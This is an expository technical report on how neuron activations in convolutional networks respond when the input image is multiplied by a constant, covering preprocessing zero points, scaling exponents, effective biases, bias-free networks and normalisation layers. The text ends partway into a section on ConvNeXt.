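# How neuron activations depend on input scale in deep convolutional networks

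## What does it mean to scale a network's input?

A convolutional neural network takes an image as a grid of numbers and applies a long chain of simple arithmetic steps to produce an answer, such as the name of the object in the picture. The constants in those steps come from training on example images, very often from ImageNet, whose training set holds 1.3 million photographs in a thousand categories. Multiplying every number in an image by the same factor makes the picture fainter or stronger but doesn't change its subject. Some of the network's intermediate values grow in proportion to that factor, while others level off, stay the same or drop to zero.

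A unit is one of those intermediate values, and its activation is the number it takes for a given image. A layer is the set of units computed in the same step. In a convolution, each unit takes a weighted sum over a small patch of the layer below. The weights are the same at every position, so one set of them (a filter, or kernel) produces a whole map of units, called a channel. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum regardless of the image. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Pooling replaces each small neighbourhood with its largest value or its average. A normalisation layer divides activations by a standard deviation, usually after subtracting a mean, and often then applies a learned multiplication and shift. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (2019) writes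 a basic layer as h = f(Wx + b), where x is the input, W the weights, b the biases and f the function applied to the sum, such as ReLU.

"Early" layers are close to the image and respond to simple features such as edges and colours, while "deep" layers are close to the output and respond to shapes and objects. Both terms are relative to a network's depth, which matters when comparing studies. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2018), in *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?*, examined the first five convolutional layers of eight networks, because AlexNet, the shallowest, has only five. The fifth layer is AlexNet's last convolutional layer but one of the earliest in ResNet-101.

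Input scale matters when researchers construct an image to find out what a unit detects. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) surveys activation maximisation, in which a program typically starts from a random image and changes the pixels step by step to raise one unit's activation. If that activation also rises whenever the whole image is scaled up, the program can raise it by scaling up the image instead of improving the pattern, and the final activation alone does not show which happened.

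### Magnitude and spatial size

In this report, scaling an input means multiplying every pixel value by the same positive number, with each pixel staying in place. Saied and Fleuret (2026) use the word in this sense in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*. They call a function f scale-equivariant when f(ay) = a f(y) for every positive a, a property mathematicians call positive homogeneity. Much of the literature on "scale" in convolutional networks instead concerns the size of objects in the picture. *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks* (2019) presents networks whose internal maps change predictably when an object appears larger or smaller, and the "rescaled" handbags and sandals in *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (2024) are photographs at different sizes.

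Results about one sense of scaling do not carry over to the other. *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks* points out that a network can use any simple function that acts on each value separately, since resizing a map and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function and then resizing. Most such functions lose this property when scaling means multiplying the values. ReLU keeps it, because doubling a number and then replacing negatives with zero gives the same result in either order. The S-shaped sigmoid only produces outputs between 0 and 1, so an output above one half cannot double when the input does.

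### Three ways to scale an image

"Multiply the image by one half" sounds unambiguous, but it leaves open which image counts as zero. There are three common answers.

Multiplying an image's raw pixel values changes its brightness, and a factor below 1 moves the image towards black. In PyTorch's *adjust_brightness* function, a factor of 0 gives a black image and a factor of 2 doubles the brightness. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) multiplied all the pixel intensities of a photograph by a factor that ran from 0, a black image, to 1, the original photograph.

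Scaling around mid-grey reduces contrast instead. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner used

I_c = (c/100) I + (1 − c/100)/2

where I is the original value and c the contrast in per cent. At c = 100 nothing changes, and as c approaches 0 every pixel approaches 0.5. They made eleven versions of each test image, from 1% to 100%. In a follow-up, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019), in *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks*, distinguish two approaches, blending the image with a grey one and modulating its Michelson contrast (the difference between the brightest and darkest values divided by their sum), and choose the latter. Their formula is in fact also a blend with a uniform grey of 0.5, so the two approaches can come to the same arithmetic. Michelson contrast does separate mid-grey scaling from a change in brightness, since multiplying raw pixels shrinks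 the difference and the sum equally and leaves the ratio as it was.

Some "contrast" controls use the image's average grey instead of mid-grey. PyTorch's *adjust_contrast* does so, according to the formula that *Contrast Implementation*, a page of documentation for another image library, reproduces from PyTorch's image package. At a factor of 0, a dark photograph becomes solid dark grey and a bright one solid light grey.

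The remaining option is to scale what the network actually receives. Before the first layer, software preprocesses the image, usually by subtracting a fixed average from each colour channel and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. The image that becomes all zeros after this step is the zero point, and scaling around it means multiplying the preprocessed numbers themselves. For a typical ImageNet network the zero point is a dull, slightly reddish grey, the average colour of the training photographs. PyTorch's *resnet50* page gives the usual constants, for red, green and blue in that order: means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. (They are less exact than three decimals suggest. According to PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, they are averages over a subset of the training images, and nobody has kept a record of which subset.)

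An orange-brown pixel might have raw red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Preprocessing changes the red value to (0.8 − 0.485)/0.229 = 1.38, and it converts the green and blue values in the same way. The table shows the result of halving the pixel by each method.

| Operation, with a factor of one half | Raw values | Values the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| None (original pixel) | 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 | 1.38, 0.64, −0.03 |
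| Towards black | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | −0.37, −0.70, −0.92 |
| Around mid-grey | 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.72, 0.42, 0.20 |
| Around the zero point | 0.64, 0.53, 0.40 | 0.69, 0.32, −0.01 |

Only the last row is half of the first. Halving the raw pixel has turned a positive red value negative and made the blue value some thirty times larger in size. The algebra is short. Write p for the raw value, m for the mean, σ for the standard deviation and x = (p − m)/σ for the preprocessed value. Multiplying p by s gives

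(sp − m)/σ = sx − (1 − s)m/σ

The first term is the scaling. The second does not depend on the pixel, so it shifts every position in a channel by the same amount. At s = 0.5 the shift is −1.06 in red, −1.02 in green and −0.90 in blue. Dimming a picture therefore both scales the network's input and shifts it uniformly towards dark. Mid-grey scaling also adds a shift, (1 − s)(0.5 − m)/σ, but it is much smaller because mid-grey lies near the average colour. At s = 0.5 it is 0.03 in red, 0.10 in green and 0.21 in blue.

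Near black, the shift contributes most of the input. As the example pixel is dimmed, its distance from zero (the square root of the sum of its three squared values) falls from 1.52 to 0.67 at a factor of about 0.71, then rises to 3.45 at black. The norm r, which is the same distance computed over all the pixels, is about 772 for a black image of 224 by 224 pixels and about 388 for a photograph whose preprocessed values have a typical size of 1. So dimming a photograph all the way to black may make the input's norm larger.

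Whether this distorts a measurement depends on the unit. The shift changes the response of a filter that responds to overall brightness, but if a filter's weights sum to zero within each colour channel, as a pure edge detector's do, its response changes only at the borders of the image. Saied and Fleuret treat behaviour under scaling and behaviour under shifts as separate properties for similar reasons. They use the term normalization equivariance only for functions that satisfy f(ay + b**1**) = a f(y) + b**1**, where **1** is an image of all ones, and they list two classical noise-removal methods, BM3D and WNNM, that meet the scaling condition but fail this stricter one.

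The zero point also differs between networks. TensorFlow's *tf.keras.applications.imagenet_utils.preprocess_input* offers three kinds of preprocessing. One uses means and standard deviations as above. Another maps pixels onto the range from −1 to 1, which puts the zero point at mid-grey, so the contrast formula only scales the input without shifting it. The third subtracts the channel averages from values between 0 and 255 without dividing, which leaves the input nearly sixty times larger than if it were divided by the standard deviation. In the follow-up, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner changed the contrast first and then applied each network's own preprocessing, which makes sense for studying how networks cope with faded photographs. As a result, though, one contrast level can stand for slightly different operations in different networks, and norms are hard to compare between them. The factor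 s is easier to compare because it is a ratio.

### The scaling curve and its exponent

A unit's scaling curve for a preprocessed image x plots the unit's activation a(sx) against s, the factor by which the image is multiplied, over a range of values of s. The same unit may have a different curve for a different image. The term comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who plotted a network's output score against the factor by which they had dimmed a photograph.

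Four shapes recur. The values below are invented for illustration, with every curve set to 1 at the original image.

| Shape | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 | Exponent at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, a = s | 0.50 | 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1 |
| Saturating, a = 2s/(1 + s) | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 0.5 |
| Invariant, a = 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Falling, a = 1.5 − 0.5s, cut off at zero | 1.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.5 |

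The saturating unit's activation never exceeds 2, however large s becomes. The falling unit's activation reaches zero at s = 3 and stays there, because ReLU sets negative values to zero.

The last column gives the scaling exponent e, the slope of the curve when both axes are logarithmic. If the input grows by 1%, the activation grows by e per cent, so an exponent of 0.5 means growth of half a per cent, and a negative exponent means that the activation shrinks. Where e stays constant over a range, doubling the input within it multiplies the activation by 2 to the power e.

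Nobody has to draw the whole curve to find the exponent at one image. By the chain rule, the rate at which a(sx) changes with s, at s = 1, is the dot product of the image with the gradient of the activation, that is, each input value times the sensitivity of the unit to that value, summed over all of them. Dividing by the activation turns this into a relative rate:

e = (x · ∇a(x)) / a(x), for a(x) above 0

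Computing the exponent takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The condition on a(x) is needed because a relative change from zero is undefined, so a ReLU unit whose output is zero has no exponent. The formula also assumes scaling around the zero point. Dimming the raw image instead requires replacing x with p/σ in the dot product, which changes the exponent of every unit that responds to the uniform shift.

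Work on denoising uses a similar quantity. The output of a positively homogeneous function equals its input multiplied by its matrix of derivatives, by Euler's theorem. Saied and Fleuret check their networks by computing the difference between the two sides, relative to the size of the output. For a single active unit, this relative gap is |a − x · ∇a|/a, which equals |1 − e|. It is 0 for a proportional unit and 1 for an invariant one. The gap is the same for exponents of 0.5 and 1.5, so e is more informative when the shape of the response matters.

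An exponent measured at one image describes the curve only near that image, so a value below 1 does not prove saturation. The straight line a = 1 + s has an exponent of 0.5 at s = 1, the same as the saturating curve in the table, but it rises without limit and its exponent approaches 1 as s grows. Biases produce such lines. Sundararajan and colleagues use "saturation" only for a response that has flattened around the input, so that the gradient there is tiny. Showing this requires several points on the curve or the exponent at several strengths.

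### One unit's magnitude and a whole layer's direction

The activations of a layer form a vector, a list of numbers with a length and a direction. Suppose a layer of three units gives (1, 2, 2) for some image. If a stronger version of the image gives (2, 4, 4), every activation has doubled, so the vector's length grows from 3 to 6 but its direction stays the same. If the stronger version instead gives (2, 2, 1), the length is still 3 but the direction has changed. An experimenter who recorded only the direction would call the layer invariant in the first case, and one who recorded only the length would call it invariant in the second.

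Published measurements differ on this point. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the vectors for a dimmed image and the full image by straight-line distance, which reflects both length and direction, and by cosine distance, which depends only on the angle. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2018) find the most active kernel at each position in a layer and count how often it is the same at two levels of contrast. This is a coarse measure of pattern. If every activation in a layer fell to a tenth of its value, the most active kernel at each position would not change, so the layer would get a perfect score even though all its units had responded in exact proportion to the input. The most active kernel can also stay the same while the kernels behind it change order.

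Classification accuracy also doesn't measure how activations scale with input. A network chooses the category with the highest output, so multiplying all the outputs by a positive constant doesn't change its answer. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner use "contrast-invariant" to mean that a network still classifies objects correctly as image contrast falls. Its units' activations could shrink with every reduction in contrast, so this invariance doesn't give a scaling exponent for any of them.

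## When is a unit's response proportional to its input?

A unit's activation is exactly proportional to input scale when no step between the image and the unit adds a constant. Most networks do add constants, which make the relationship nonlinear. These constants can make a unit's activation level off or drop to zero as the input gets stronger, even though ReLU has no upper limit.

### Networks without biases

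Take the steps of a network one at a time and multiply the input of each by a positive factor s. A convolution without a bias computes weighted sums, and s factors out of a sum. (Many networks pad the borders of an image with zeros, which does no harm, because s times zero is still zero.) ReLU passes the factor on too, since a positive factor doesn't change a number's sign. The same goes for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.1 instead of replacing them with zero. In max pooling, the largest value in a neighbourhood is still the largest after all of them have grown by the same factor. Average pooling is just another weighted sum. A skip connection adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, or places the two side by side, and either way s factors out. In symbols:

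W(sx) = s Wx

max(0, sz) = s max(0, z)

max(sz₁, sz₂) = s max(z₁, z₂)

sz₁ + sz₂ = s(z₁ + z₂)

If the first layer turns x into h, it turns sx into sh. The second layer then receives sh and returns s times its former output, and the same holds for each later layer. Every unit therefore satisfies a(sx) = s a(x), so its scaling exponent is 1 wherever it is active. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2019) proves this for ReLU networks, including those with skip connections. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) gives a more general test. A bias-free network passes if each activation function consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero and each pooling step is linear or picks a value by its rank, such as the largest or smallest. AlexNet, VGG and one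 variant of ResNet pass once their biases are removed.

Mohan and colleagues describe this property as invariance to scaling, as does *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Heckel and Krahmer, 2023). The relation between input and output stays the same, but the activations change whenever s does.

A proportional response isn't necessarily linear. A linear function gives the same result whether it processes two images separately and adds the outputs or adds the images first. ReLU doesn't do this, since ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1, but ReLU(1 − 1) is 0. So a bias-free network can still respond to patterns in complicated ways. Building on earlier work by Tang and colleagues, Bamberger and colleagues show that bias-free ReLU networks with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) can approximate any continuous, positively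 homogeneous function as closely as one likes. One hidden layer isn't enough, however wide it is. Without biases, a network with one hidden layer computes f(x) as a weighted sum of terms ReLU(w·x). Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the difference f(x) − f(−x) is always linear in x, and many positively homogeneous functions don't have this property.

### What biases change

Write a(x; b) for a unit's activation when b stands for all the biases in the network. With a bias, the first layer computes

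W₁(sx) + b₁ = s(W₁x + b₁/s)

ReLU and pooling pass the factor s on. The second layer then receives s times some vector h and computes W₂(sh) + b₂ = s(W₂h + b₂/s). Continuing to the unit gives

a(sx; b) = s a(x; b/s)

When the input is scaled by s, a unit's response is s times what it would be for the original input if every bias were divided by s. At s = 0.1, for instance, the response is a tenth of what the full image would produce with biases ten times as large. Dimming an image therefore has the same effect as enlarging the biases, apart from the overall factor of s.

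The identity follows from a lemma by Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. They make all the biases proportional to the norm of the input and show that the resulting function is positively homogeneous. A paper on training algorithms, *Unit-Consistent (UC) Adjoint for GSD and Backprop in Deep Learning Applications* (2026), states the same requirement for a single layer, that if its outputs change by some factor, its biases must change by that factor too. Leaving the biases unscaled is like adding two lengths of 1 metre after converting only one of them to centimetres, which gives 101 instead of 200.

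For very faint images, a unit's response depends mainly on the biases. As s approaches 0, a(sx) approaches a(0), the unit's response to the zero point, which is the same for every image. If the unit is active at the zero point, its scaling curve starts at a positive value and is nearly flat on log-log axes for small s, with an exponent close to 0. A unit whose ReLU input is negative at the zero point outputs 0 until s is large enough to make that input positive.

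All this assumes scaling around the zero point. Darkening a photograph towards black adds a uniform shift, but the identity can absorb it. The network receives p/σ − m/σ, where p is the raw pixel value, and the fixed part −m/σ can move into the first layer as an additional bias of −W₁(m/σ). The identity then holds for scaling raw pixels, with this altered first-layer bias. (At the borders the extra bias is different, because the padding doesn't go through the preprocessing.)

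Batch normalisation also supplies biases, even though software doesn't list all of them under that name. During training this layer takes its mean and standard deviation from the current batch of images. At test time it uses fixed averages from training instead. With a stored mean μ, a stored standard deviation τ, a learned multiplier γ and a learned shift β, it computes

γ(z − μ)/τ + β = (γ/τ)z + (β − γμ/τ)

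The first term multiplies z by a constant, as a weight does, and the second is a bias. With γ = 1, μ = 3, τ = 2 and β = 0.5, the layer halves z and subtracts 1. A network whose convolutions have no bias parameters can therefore still have a bias in every channel, and setting β to zero doesn't remove it unless μ is also zero. Etmann and colleagues count the stored means among the biases, and Mohan and colleagues had to remove both the means and the shifts to make their networks bias-free. Layers that compute their statistics from the current image behave differently.

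### The effective bias

For a given image, each ReLU in the network is either on or off. While this pattern lasts, every ReLU just multiplies by 1 or 0, and each max-pooling step copies one fixed position. The unit's activation is then a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant:

a(x) = v·x + d

The images that share one pattern form a linear region, and v and d change only when the image moves to another region. For a network with one hidden layer, let M be a matrix that keeps the active hidden units and sets the rest to zero. The unit computes w₂·M(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, so

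v·x = w₂·MW₁x and d = w₂·Mb₁ + b₂

The constant d is the effective bias. Each bias in the network contributes to it after passing through the weights on every active path up to the unit. Mohan and colleagues call it the "net bias", and Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, give the formula for any number of layers.

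The scaling exponent follows directly. Inside a linear region the gradient of a is v, so

e = (x·∇a)/a = (v·x)/a = (a − d)/a = 1 − d/a

The exponent therefore depends only on how large the effective bias is compared with the activation.

| Effective bias | Exponent | If the input grows by 1%, the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Above 1 | Grows by more than 1% |
| Zero | 1 | Grows by 1% |
| Between 0 and a | Between 0 and 1 | Grows by less than 1% |
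| Equal to a | 0 | Stays the same |
| Above a | Below 0 | Shrinks |

Units with exponents above 1 have a threshold. For example, the unit ReLU(s − 1) has an activation of 1 and an effective bias of −1 at s = 2, so its exponent there is 2. It has only just become active, so a small increase in the input increases its activation by a large proportion.

Etmann and colleagues give a way to compute d without tracing any paths. Their homogeneous decomposition of a class score (one of the network's final outputs, before any conversion to probabilities) also holds for a unit inside the network:

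a(x) = x·∇ₓa + b·∇_b a

Multiplying the image x and all the biases b by a positive number s multiplies the unit's activation a by s, so a is positively homogeneous in x and b together. By Euler's theorem, a is therefore the sum of two terms, a = x·∇ₓa + b·∇_b a. The second term, called the effective bias, is each bias times the unit's sensitivity to it, summed over all the biases. Both terms can be computed with one backward pass through the network.

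They also measured how large the constant part is in practice. Starting from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they fine-tuned versions with increasingly strong penalties on the gradient of the training loss, which make a network harder to mislead with tiny changes to the image. For each version, they took the difference between the winning class's score and a close competitor's. The median size of the part of this difference that scales with the image was about 40% of the median size of the whole difference in the least robust version and almost 100% in the most robust. (One sentence in the paper attributes these percentages to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but the graph's caption and the next sentence only fit ImageNet.) A smaller network on MNIST showed the opposite trend, with the proportion staying close to 100% at first and then falling below half in the most robust versions. So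 how close a network is to proportional can depend on its training, even when the architecture is the same.

These percentages concern a difference between two scores, so any effective bias that the two share cancels out. Etmann and colleagues point out that each score on its own may still have a large effective bias, and another of their results suggests that it does. For the winning score in their ImageNet model, x·∇a divided by the length of the gradient had a median of approximately zero. The exponent of a positive score has the same sign as x·∇a, so for roughly half of the images, slightly strengthening the image would have lowered the winning score.

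### How unbounded units level off and decline

Two hidden units are enough to show how a response can fall as its input grows. Let the input be a single number s, and let

h₁ = ReLU(s) and h₂ = ReLU(s − 2)

h₁ responds to any positive input, while h₂ has a bias of −2 and only responds once s exceeds 2. Two units in the next layer subtract h₂ from h₁ with different weights.

| s | h₁ | h₂ | ReLU(h₁ − h₂) | ReLU(h₁ − 1.5h₂) |
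|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Up to s = 2, both output units respond in exact proportion to the input. Above that, ReLU(h₁ − h₂) equals s − (s − 2), so it stays at 2. ReLU(h₁ − 1.5h₂) follows 3 − 0.5s, falling from its peak of 2 at s = 2 until it reaches zero at s = 6, where it stays. The first output saturates and the second declines, even though both hidden units keep growing, because h₂ is subtracted from h₁ and starts growing later.

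The exponents agree with the formula. Once h₂ is on, its bias of −2 enters ReLU(h₁ − h₂) with a weight of −1, so the effective bias is +2. The activation is also 2, so e = 1 − 2/2 = 0. For ReLU(h₁ − 1.5h₂), the effective bias is −1.5 × (−2) = 3. At s = 4 the activation is 1, so the exponent is 1 − 3/1 = −2. Both effective biases are positive even though the network's only bias is negative, so the signs of the biases alone don't show which way a deep unit's curve will bend.

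The rescaling identity gives the same values as the table. For s = 4, we keep the input at 1 and divide the bias by 4, which gives −0.5. Then h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0.5, and the two output units give 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying these outputs by 4 gives 2 and 1.

A curve that rises and then flattens needs at least two layers. A single ReLU unit acting directly on the image computes ReLU(s w·x + b), a straight line cut off at zero, which can rise or fall but not both. The flat stretch in the example is perfectly flat only because the weights cancel exactly. In a trained network they rarely would, so a stretch that looks flat will usually have a slight slope.

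### What happens to very strong inputs

As s grows, the biases in a(x; b/s) shrink towards zero. Dividing both sides of the identity by s gives

a(sx; b)/s → a(x; 0)

A unit's long-run growth therefore depends on how the same network would respond to the same image with all its biases removed.

Hein and colleagues prove a lemma that makes this more exact. As s grows, the scaled image sx moves away from the zero point along a straight line. The network has finitely many linear regions, and each is convex, so a straight line can't leave a region and come back to it. The path therefore eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From some strength onwards, the scaling curve is a straight line with slope a(x; 0).

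As the input scale grows, a ReLU unit can eventually behave in one of three ways. If the bias-free network gives it a positive activation, the unit eventually grows along a straight line and its exponent approaches 1. If the bias-free activation is zero, the unit settles at either zero or a constant positive level, since ReLU stops any decline at zero. In the example, removing the biases makes h₁ and h₂ equal, so both output units have a bias-free activation of zero. If the second weight were −0.5, the bias-free activation would be 0.5s. The curve would still bend at s = 2, but its exponent would climb back from 0.67 at s = 4 to 0.91 at s = 20.

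Hein and colleagues use the lemma to explain why networks can be very confident about meaningless inputs. Most classifiers convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. The theorem covers networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU, fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, max or average pooling and a linear output layer, provided that no two classes have identical weights v within any one linear region. Then for almost every input x, some class has a probability that approaches 1 as s goes to infinity. In the last region, the difference between two class scores is s(v₁ − v₂)·x plus a constant, so the score of the class with the largest v·x exceeds every other score by an amount that grows without limit. The exceptions are inputs for which two classes tie exactly. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy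 for overconfidence, only means that s has to be larger to produce the same confidence.

The condition on the weights rules out a network in which every unit feeding the output levels off or drops to zero, because v would then be zero for every class. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating the condition, but they don't prove that trained networks satisfy it.

Hein and colleagues tested the prediction on images of random noise with pixel values between 0 and 1, multiplying each image until the network assigned some class a probability of 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers). Most of the scaled inputs exceed the allowed pixel range, so they are no longer valid images, and the theorem doesn't apply directly to images within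 that range. But when the researchers forced the scaled noise back into the range, each network still classified at least 98.7% of it with confidence above 95%. Training the networks to be unsure about noise raised the median factor to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and about 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST, but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

### Networks trained without biases

Removing the biases from a trained network would change what it computes, so Hesse and colleagues trained new networks without biases on ImageNet. They compared top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images whose correct category is among the five highest scores. They also compared two ways of scoring individual pixels. One multiplies each input value by its gradient. The other, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the path from the zero point to the image before multiplying. In a positively homogeneous network, the gradient is the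 same along this path, so the two methods should agree.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference between attributions with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowers accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Hesse and colleagues found this surprising because earlier work had treated biases as important. They suggest, but don't test, that the networks learn some form of averaging across a layer to compensate. A bias-free network must still give every class a score of zero at the zero point, so it can't rank any class above another for a uniform image of the corresponding colour.

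The large differences in the networks with biases show that the gradient changes a great deal between the zero point and an ordinary photograph, which could not happen if the scores were proportional to input scale. These differences can't be converted into exponents, however, because they compare attributions pixel by pixel.

Hesse and colleagues then multiplied the test images by factors below 1. The ordinary AlexNet lost much of its accuracy, while the bias-free one lost none, although neither was trained specifically for low contrast. The bias-free network must keep its accuracy because all its class scores shrink by the same factor. Adding a softmax would preserve the chosen class but not its probability, although Hesse and colleagues say the softmax output would also be invariant to contrast. With two classes and scores of 5 and 0, the softmax probability of the first is 99.3%. At a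 tenth of the contrast, the scores are 0.5 and 0, and the probability drops to 62%.

Mohan and colleagues compared four network architectures for removing noise from photographs, each with and without biases. They trained each network on a limited range of noise levels and tested it on others. In the networks with biases, the effective bias was small within the training range but grew very rapidly beyond it, and the quality of the results fell sharply at the same point. The bias-free versions performed about as well within the training range and continued to work far outside it. One bias-free network, trained on noise with a standard deviation of at most 10 for pixel values up to 255, cleaned an image whose noise had a standard deviation of 90.

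This is good evidence that effective biases can change a great deal when inputs differ from the training images. It is less clear that proportionality explains the improvement. Scaling a noisy photograph scales the picture and the noise together, so the identity f(sx) = s f(x) doesn't cover the case where only the noise increases. Mohan and colleagues say that their observations don't fully explain how the bias-free networks generalise so well.

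### Scaling the input and scaling the weights

Recent research on "homogeneous" networks often concerns a different property, which is how the output scales with the weights when the image stays fixed. According to *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025), a bias-free ReLU network with m layers is m-homogeneous in its weights. Doubling all the weights in such a network with ten layers multiplies its output by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, because each layer contributes a factor of two, whereas doubling the image only doubles the output. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) also uses the term for homogeneity in the weights, as does *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025), by Cai, Zhou and colleagues. The latter extends results about training to "near-homogeneous" networks, in which the departure from exact homogeneity grows more slowly than the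 output as the weights get larger.

A network can be homogeneous in its parameters but not in its input, or the reverse. The small network w₂ReLU(w₁x + b) is homogeneous in its parameters, since doubling w₁, w₂ and b quadruples the output, but its bias prevents it from being homogeneous in x. A skip connection around a convolution, x + Wx, is homogeneous in x but not in W, because doubling W leaves the first term unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore count residual connections, which are skip connections of this kind, among the things that make a network non-homogeneous, even though they don't stop a unit's response from being proportional to its input.

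In work on image denoising, the scaling generally does apply to the input. *Net2Net* (2025) repeats the proof by Mohan and colleagues for DRUNet, a widely used bias-free denoiser. Saied and Fleuret use a bias-free network as one of their baselines. The denoiser in *Learning Affine-Equivariant Proximal Operators* (2026) must be the gradient of another function. The paper makes that function homogeneous of degree 2, so doubling the input quadruples the function's output, and the gradient is then proportional to the input.

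Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, checked numerically whether one trained network's output scales in proportion to its input. The network's convolutions have no biases, its batch normalisation only divides by a stored standard deviation, and it uses leaky ReLU because GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, isn't positively homogeneous. Markou compared the output for a scaled image with the scaled output for the original. The relative difference was exactly zero when the scaling factor was a power of two, which computers can multiply by without rounding, and below 0.0001 for factors such as 0.3 and 3.7. Including one layer normalisation, which divides by a statistic of the current image, raised the difference to about 0.9. Markou warns that the property has to be checked again for each trained network.

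## What do normalisation layers and bounded activation functions do to input scale?

Layer normalisation divides activations by a measure of their own size, which cancels most of any change in input scale. This is why it made Markou's denoiser lose its proportionality. Other components cap the response, and one in AlexNet makes it fall.

Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, write four common normalisation layers with one formula:

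γ(z − μ)/√(τ² + ε) + β

This is the batch normalisation formula with a small constant ε added to prevent division by zero. The layers differ in which activations they use to compute the mean μ and the standard deviation τ. Layer normalisation uses all the channels and positions of one image. Instance normalisation uses the positions of one channel in one image, and group normalisation uses a block of channels in one image, with 32 blocks per layer by default. Batch normalisation uses one channel across every image in the batch.

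### Dividing by the current image's own statistics

If every activation in a layer h grows by a factor s, so do the mean and the standard deviation. Leaving out ε,

(sh − sμ)/(sτ) = (h − μ)/τ, so LN(sh) = LN(h)

where LN stands for layer normalisation. The same argument works for instance and group normalisation. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, use it to show that rescaling a single input doesn't change a network's prediction. *New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* (2020) describes the operation geometrically. The layer centres the vector of m activations and places it on a sphere of radius √m, which keeps its direction and fixes its length.

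The constant ε breaks the invariance for very faint inputs. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) gives the size of the centred output for a channel of n positions as |γ|√n τ/√(τ² + ε). Scaling the input replaces τ with sτ, and differentiating on log-log axes gives

e = ε/(s²τ² + ε)

The exponent is close to 1 when the standard deviation of the activations is far below √ε, and close to 0 when it is far above. With ε = 0.000001, the exponent is 0.5 at a standard deviation of 0.001, so ε rarely matters for ordinary images.

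Biases matter more. Neither Ba and colleagues nor *New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* include a bias between the weights and the normalisation. With one, dividing everything inside the layer by s gives

LN(sWx + b) = LN(Wx + b/s)

(This is exact only if ε also becomes ε/s² on the right.) Input scale now affects the output only through its ratio to the biases. For strong inputs the output approaches LN(Wx), which doesn't depend on s, and for weak inputs it approaches LN(b), which doesn't depend on the image.

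In a three-channel layer with Wx = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 1, 0), scaling the input x by s means the normalisation receives (s, 1, 0). Its first output is (2s − 1)/√(2(s² − s + 1)). The table gives the first two channels after a ReLU.

| s | First channel | Second channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0 |

The image drives the first channel, which becomes active at s = 0.5 and whose activation then levels off just above 1.41. Its exponent falls from 1.5 at s = 1 to 0.07 at s = 4. The second channel is active only because of its bias, and it becomes inactive once the image outweighs that bias. So when biases come before a layer that is scale-invariant in theory, the layer can still contain some units whose activations rise with input scale and others whose activations fall.

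### Where ConvNeXt normalises

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a ResNet rebuilt step by step with design choices from transformers, a newer type of network. In PyTorch's implementation (*Source code for torchvision.models.convnext*), ConvNeXt starts with a convolution with a bias, which turns each patch of 4 by 4 pixels into 96 channel values in the smallest version. Layer normalisation follows, with no activation function in between.

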